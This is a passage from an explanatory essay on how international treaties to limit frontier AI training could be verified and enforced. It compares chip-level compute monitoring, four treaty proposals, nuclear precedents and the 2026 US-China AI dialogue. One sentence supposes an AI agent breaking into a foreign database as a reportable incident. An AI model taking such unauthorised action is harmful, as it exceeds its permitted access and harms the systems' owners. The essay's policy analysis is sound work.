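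Counters inside the chips could reveal an undeclared run. One design Ansari describes would take up less than 1% of an H100. But leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If they started today, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Baker and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper. They described six largely independent layers of checking, including monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. But they acknowledged that engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

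Ansari wants hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, but does not require it to be tamper-proof. That is a reasonable standard for a large data centre, where inspectors can come back and ask questions. It works less well if the offender needs only a few weeks to finish a model and copy it.

### Four proposals compared

Nobody has put a full treaty on frontier AI before the world's governments for signature. Researchers have written several proposals, which differ in how much they would forbid.

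Belfield would leave most of the checking to national regulators. A company would notify its government before a frontier training run and might later have to show that the run was acceptably safe. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would start by testing models and move on to trial inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The Secure Chips Agreement would reserve advanced chips for countries whose rules the agency had approved.

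Auditors could also check whether chips were busy, without seeing anyone's code, by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replied late might be working on an undeclared run.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping AI runs above a set computing limit everywhere. Chips would count their own operations and halt at a ceiling, or need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Governments would keep a global register of chips, identify large customers and limit production. They acknowledge that neither the political will nor all of the technology exists yet.

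Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2025. Companies could train models above its compute threshold only under strict oversight. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' security and decision-making. If the risks were unacceptable, the institutes could order a pause.

The proposal that goes furthest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Unlike the other three proposals, it contains treaty articles. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a twentieth of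 the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A separate limit would apply to further training of existing models.

| Proposal | Who joins first | Limit | What inspectors examine | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Regulation above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | National regulators, then data centres | Loss of access to advanced chips |
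| Al Ramiah and colleagues | As many countries as possible | No runs above an adjustable ceiling | Chip supplies, customers and computing records | Chips that stop working, seizures and fines |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Countries linked by their safety institutes | Oversight above a compute threshold | Models, security and company decisions | An order to pause |
| MIRI | The United States and China | No runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | All large groups of chips, and some research | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

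The limits would also move in opposite directions. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only the few largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower theirs as methods improved, to keep a certain level of capability out of reach. Governments would need to agree on one of these aims before negotiating a threshold.

MIRI's draft addresses falling training costs by restricting the research that lowers them. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. This threshold seems extraordinarily strict, although 16 H100s could complete a 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP run in 18 days. They would need almost five years for 10<sup>24</sup>. The restriction on research is much harder to enforce than the monitoring of chips, which inspectors can count, because a new training method may exist only as a few pages of mathematics.

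### Force against a state that refuses

Most of these penalties are milder versions of things that governments already do. The exception is MIRI's article on "protective actions", which would let a member act against any country, member or not, if there was credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Members would normally first try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data centre.

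A treaty cannot create a right to use force against a non-party. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under article 51, which refers to an armed attack. MIRI's draft treaty relies on self-defence, on the theory that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Even governments that accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent. Few would accept that a training run met that test, especially when experts disagree about what the model would do.

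The political difficulty is greater. An attack on a data centre in a small country might succeed, but most data centres are in countries with nuclear weapons. In a related 2025 proposal, which Hatz discusses, Hendrycks and colleagues describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers would refrain from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. This needs no treaty or inspectors, but each side must know how close the other is to superintelligence, and a mistaken guess could start a war.

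MIRI's draft would also make withdrawal harder than the NPT does. A member could withdraw on the same ground, extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests, but would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build the forbidden systems afterwards, and it would remain subject to protective actions. On paper, this closes the gap North Korea used, but a government leaving in order to build such a system would be unlikely to help inspectors confirm that it couldn't. The other three proposals only outline institutions, so negotiators would still have to write their exit clauses.

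### Whether the nuclear rules are a good model

Many critics think AI treaties shouldn't be modelled on nuclear ones, because a bomb has one purpose, while the same AI model can write a tax return or help a hacker. Hatz collects several more specific objections.

Private companies do most AI research, whereas governments ran the early bomb programmes. This objection to using arms control as a model for AI is the easiest to answer, because inspectors already visit privately owned reactors and chemical factories, and states know how to turn a treaty into rules for companies. But the precedents don't show how a government would behave when the companies it had to restrain were among the most valuable in its economy.

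Critics also object that software is intangible and therefore hard to detect. Belfield replies that the chips, power supplies and buildings are physical, expensive and concentrated in few hands. This answers the objection for training, but does little to answer it for model weights that have already left their developer's control. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if AI progress came to depend less on compute or if training across scattered sites became practical.

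There is also no agreed threshold for when an AI model becomes dangerous. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium comes from physics and experience of making bombs. Nobody knows how many computing operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and the answer depends on the data, the training method and the user. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute as a rough substitute that regulators can measure before a model exists. The IAEA's figure is also disputed, and inspectors use it anyway. But unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months, so a fixed compute threshold would become outdated.

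Time may be the most serious difficulty. The IAEA opened 12 years after the first atomic bomb, the NPT took effect 13 years after that, and the Additional Protocol came another 27 years later. Belfield answers that governments can build the system in steps and have already taken the first ones. But Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making all the advanced chips, and that this may change before the necessary devices are ready.

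Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that even where AI differs from nuclear technology, nuclear history can help researchers identify policies that would fail for AI before anyone tries them. The history also shows that governments have seriously considered ideas that would normally seem absurd. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

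The Baruch Plan's failure is probably more useful to drafters of an AI treaty than the NPT's success. A cap that froze today's positions would leave the United States with most of the world's compute and many of the best models. China would have good reason to see it as another Baruch Plan, and would probably ask for chips or access to models in return.

### Who would control the controls

An agency that could switch off any advanced chip would have extraordinary power over the world's economy, as would any government that controlled it. Ansari considers this more a political obstacle than a technical one. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on the chips would not want the United States or China to be able to turn them off. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked one out in detail. Requiring more approvals would make abuse harder but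 slow the response in an emergency.

Poorer countries also object to ending the release of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A country without its own data centres can currently download such a model and adapt it. If a treaty ended these releases, that country would have to rent access from a foreign company on the company's terms. Gomes cites a study which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer AI chips. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with such chips, and all other countries combined had 52.

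Gomes argues that bans could also reduce safety by driving users to smuggled chips, unmonitored software and suppliers in less strict countries. This concern is real, since restricted chips have been smuggled into China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* instead proposes keeping models open and putting more of the safeguards in the chips, under an international body similar to the IAEA. But chip safeguards would not cover the millions of older machines that can already run smaller models. The case for keeping models open is strongest for those well behind the frontier, where the benefit to poorer countries is large and the extra danger is probably small.

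A strict cap would also deprive everyone of the research and medical treatments that stronger models might have produced. MIRI's draft would preserve many benefits by letting people keep using today's AI for purposes considered safe. The rest of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is, which inspections cannot determine. People who think uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept decades of delay, but those who put the risk at one in a million will see the cap as a terrible mistake.

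### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started with something much smaller than the proposed treaties. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials from the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

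ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts. The American text, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" and puts the next exchange "in" November.

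Neither quoted passage defines an incident. An agent that breaks into a foreign database might count, or perhaps only one that threatens lives. The texts set no deadline for a warning and do not require anyone to share a model, stop a run or admit an inspector. The public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

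A government can also only warn about what it knows. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion almost three months after it happened. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could not have used the new channel to warn Beijing that summer unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner, either by choice or because American law required it.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also argues that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

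In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides in the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful but difficult. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing more complex safety technology took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, a good test of an AI model's hacking ability may reveal which attacks the tester already knows.

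After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. The leaders met, but neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place.

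Other signs that month pointed away from a treaty. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Even if he is right, Chinese officials will find it harder to discuss the workings of their laboratories with a government trying to keep those laboratories behind.

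The incident channel could still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline did not remove any weapons. The two countries signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but fear after the crisis probably led to both agreements.

### Why two signatures would matter more than 190

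If every country except the United States and China ratified a cap on training, the treaty would cover about 18% of the compute added since 2022, based on Epoch AI's estimate. If only those two countries ratified it, it would cover about 82%.

The United States and China each have a reason not to stop first. If the United States stopped and China continued, China could take the lead, and American officials use this argument against restraint. China could make the same argument about stopping alone while the United States has several times as much compute. Either country would want a cap only if it believed the other would obey, so the quality of inspection affects whether they sign as well as what happens afterwards. If either government thinks that winning the race is safe and worth more than a mutual halt, it will not agree to one even if inspection is perfect.

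Rivals have accepted such inspection before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty did not require the UN's permission or any other country's signature. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

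A similar arrangement for AI might station Chinese inspectors at a data centre in Texas and American inspectors at one in Inner Mongolia. They could watch deliveries of chips and read the electricity meters without seeing any code. Ansari considers these methods ready today, and they would be enough to detect a large new cluster at a declared site. They would not show what the existing chips were being used to train, and both governments would worry about spying.

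Other countries would still matter, because a developer could move to the Gulf and a training run small enough to escape notice could take place almost anywhere. But the United States and China could hold their own companies to the cap and sell chips and cloud services only to buyers who follow it. Few other countries could replace those supplies. The two could also take a joint draft resolution to the Security Council, which neither would veto. It would still need seven more votes, and Russia, France or the United Kingdom could veto it.
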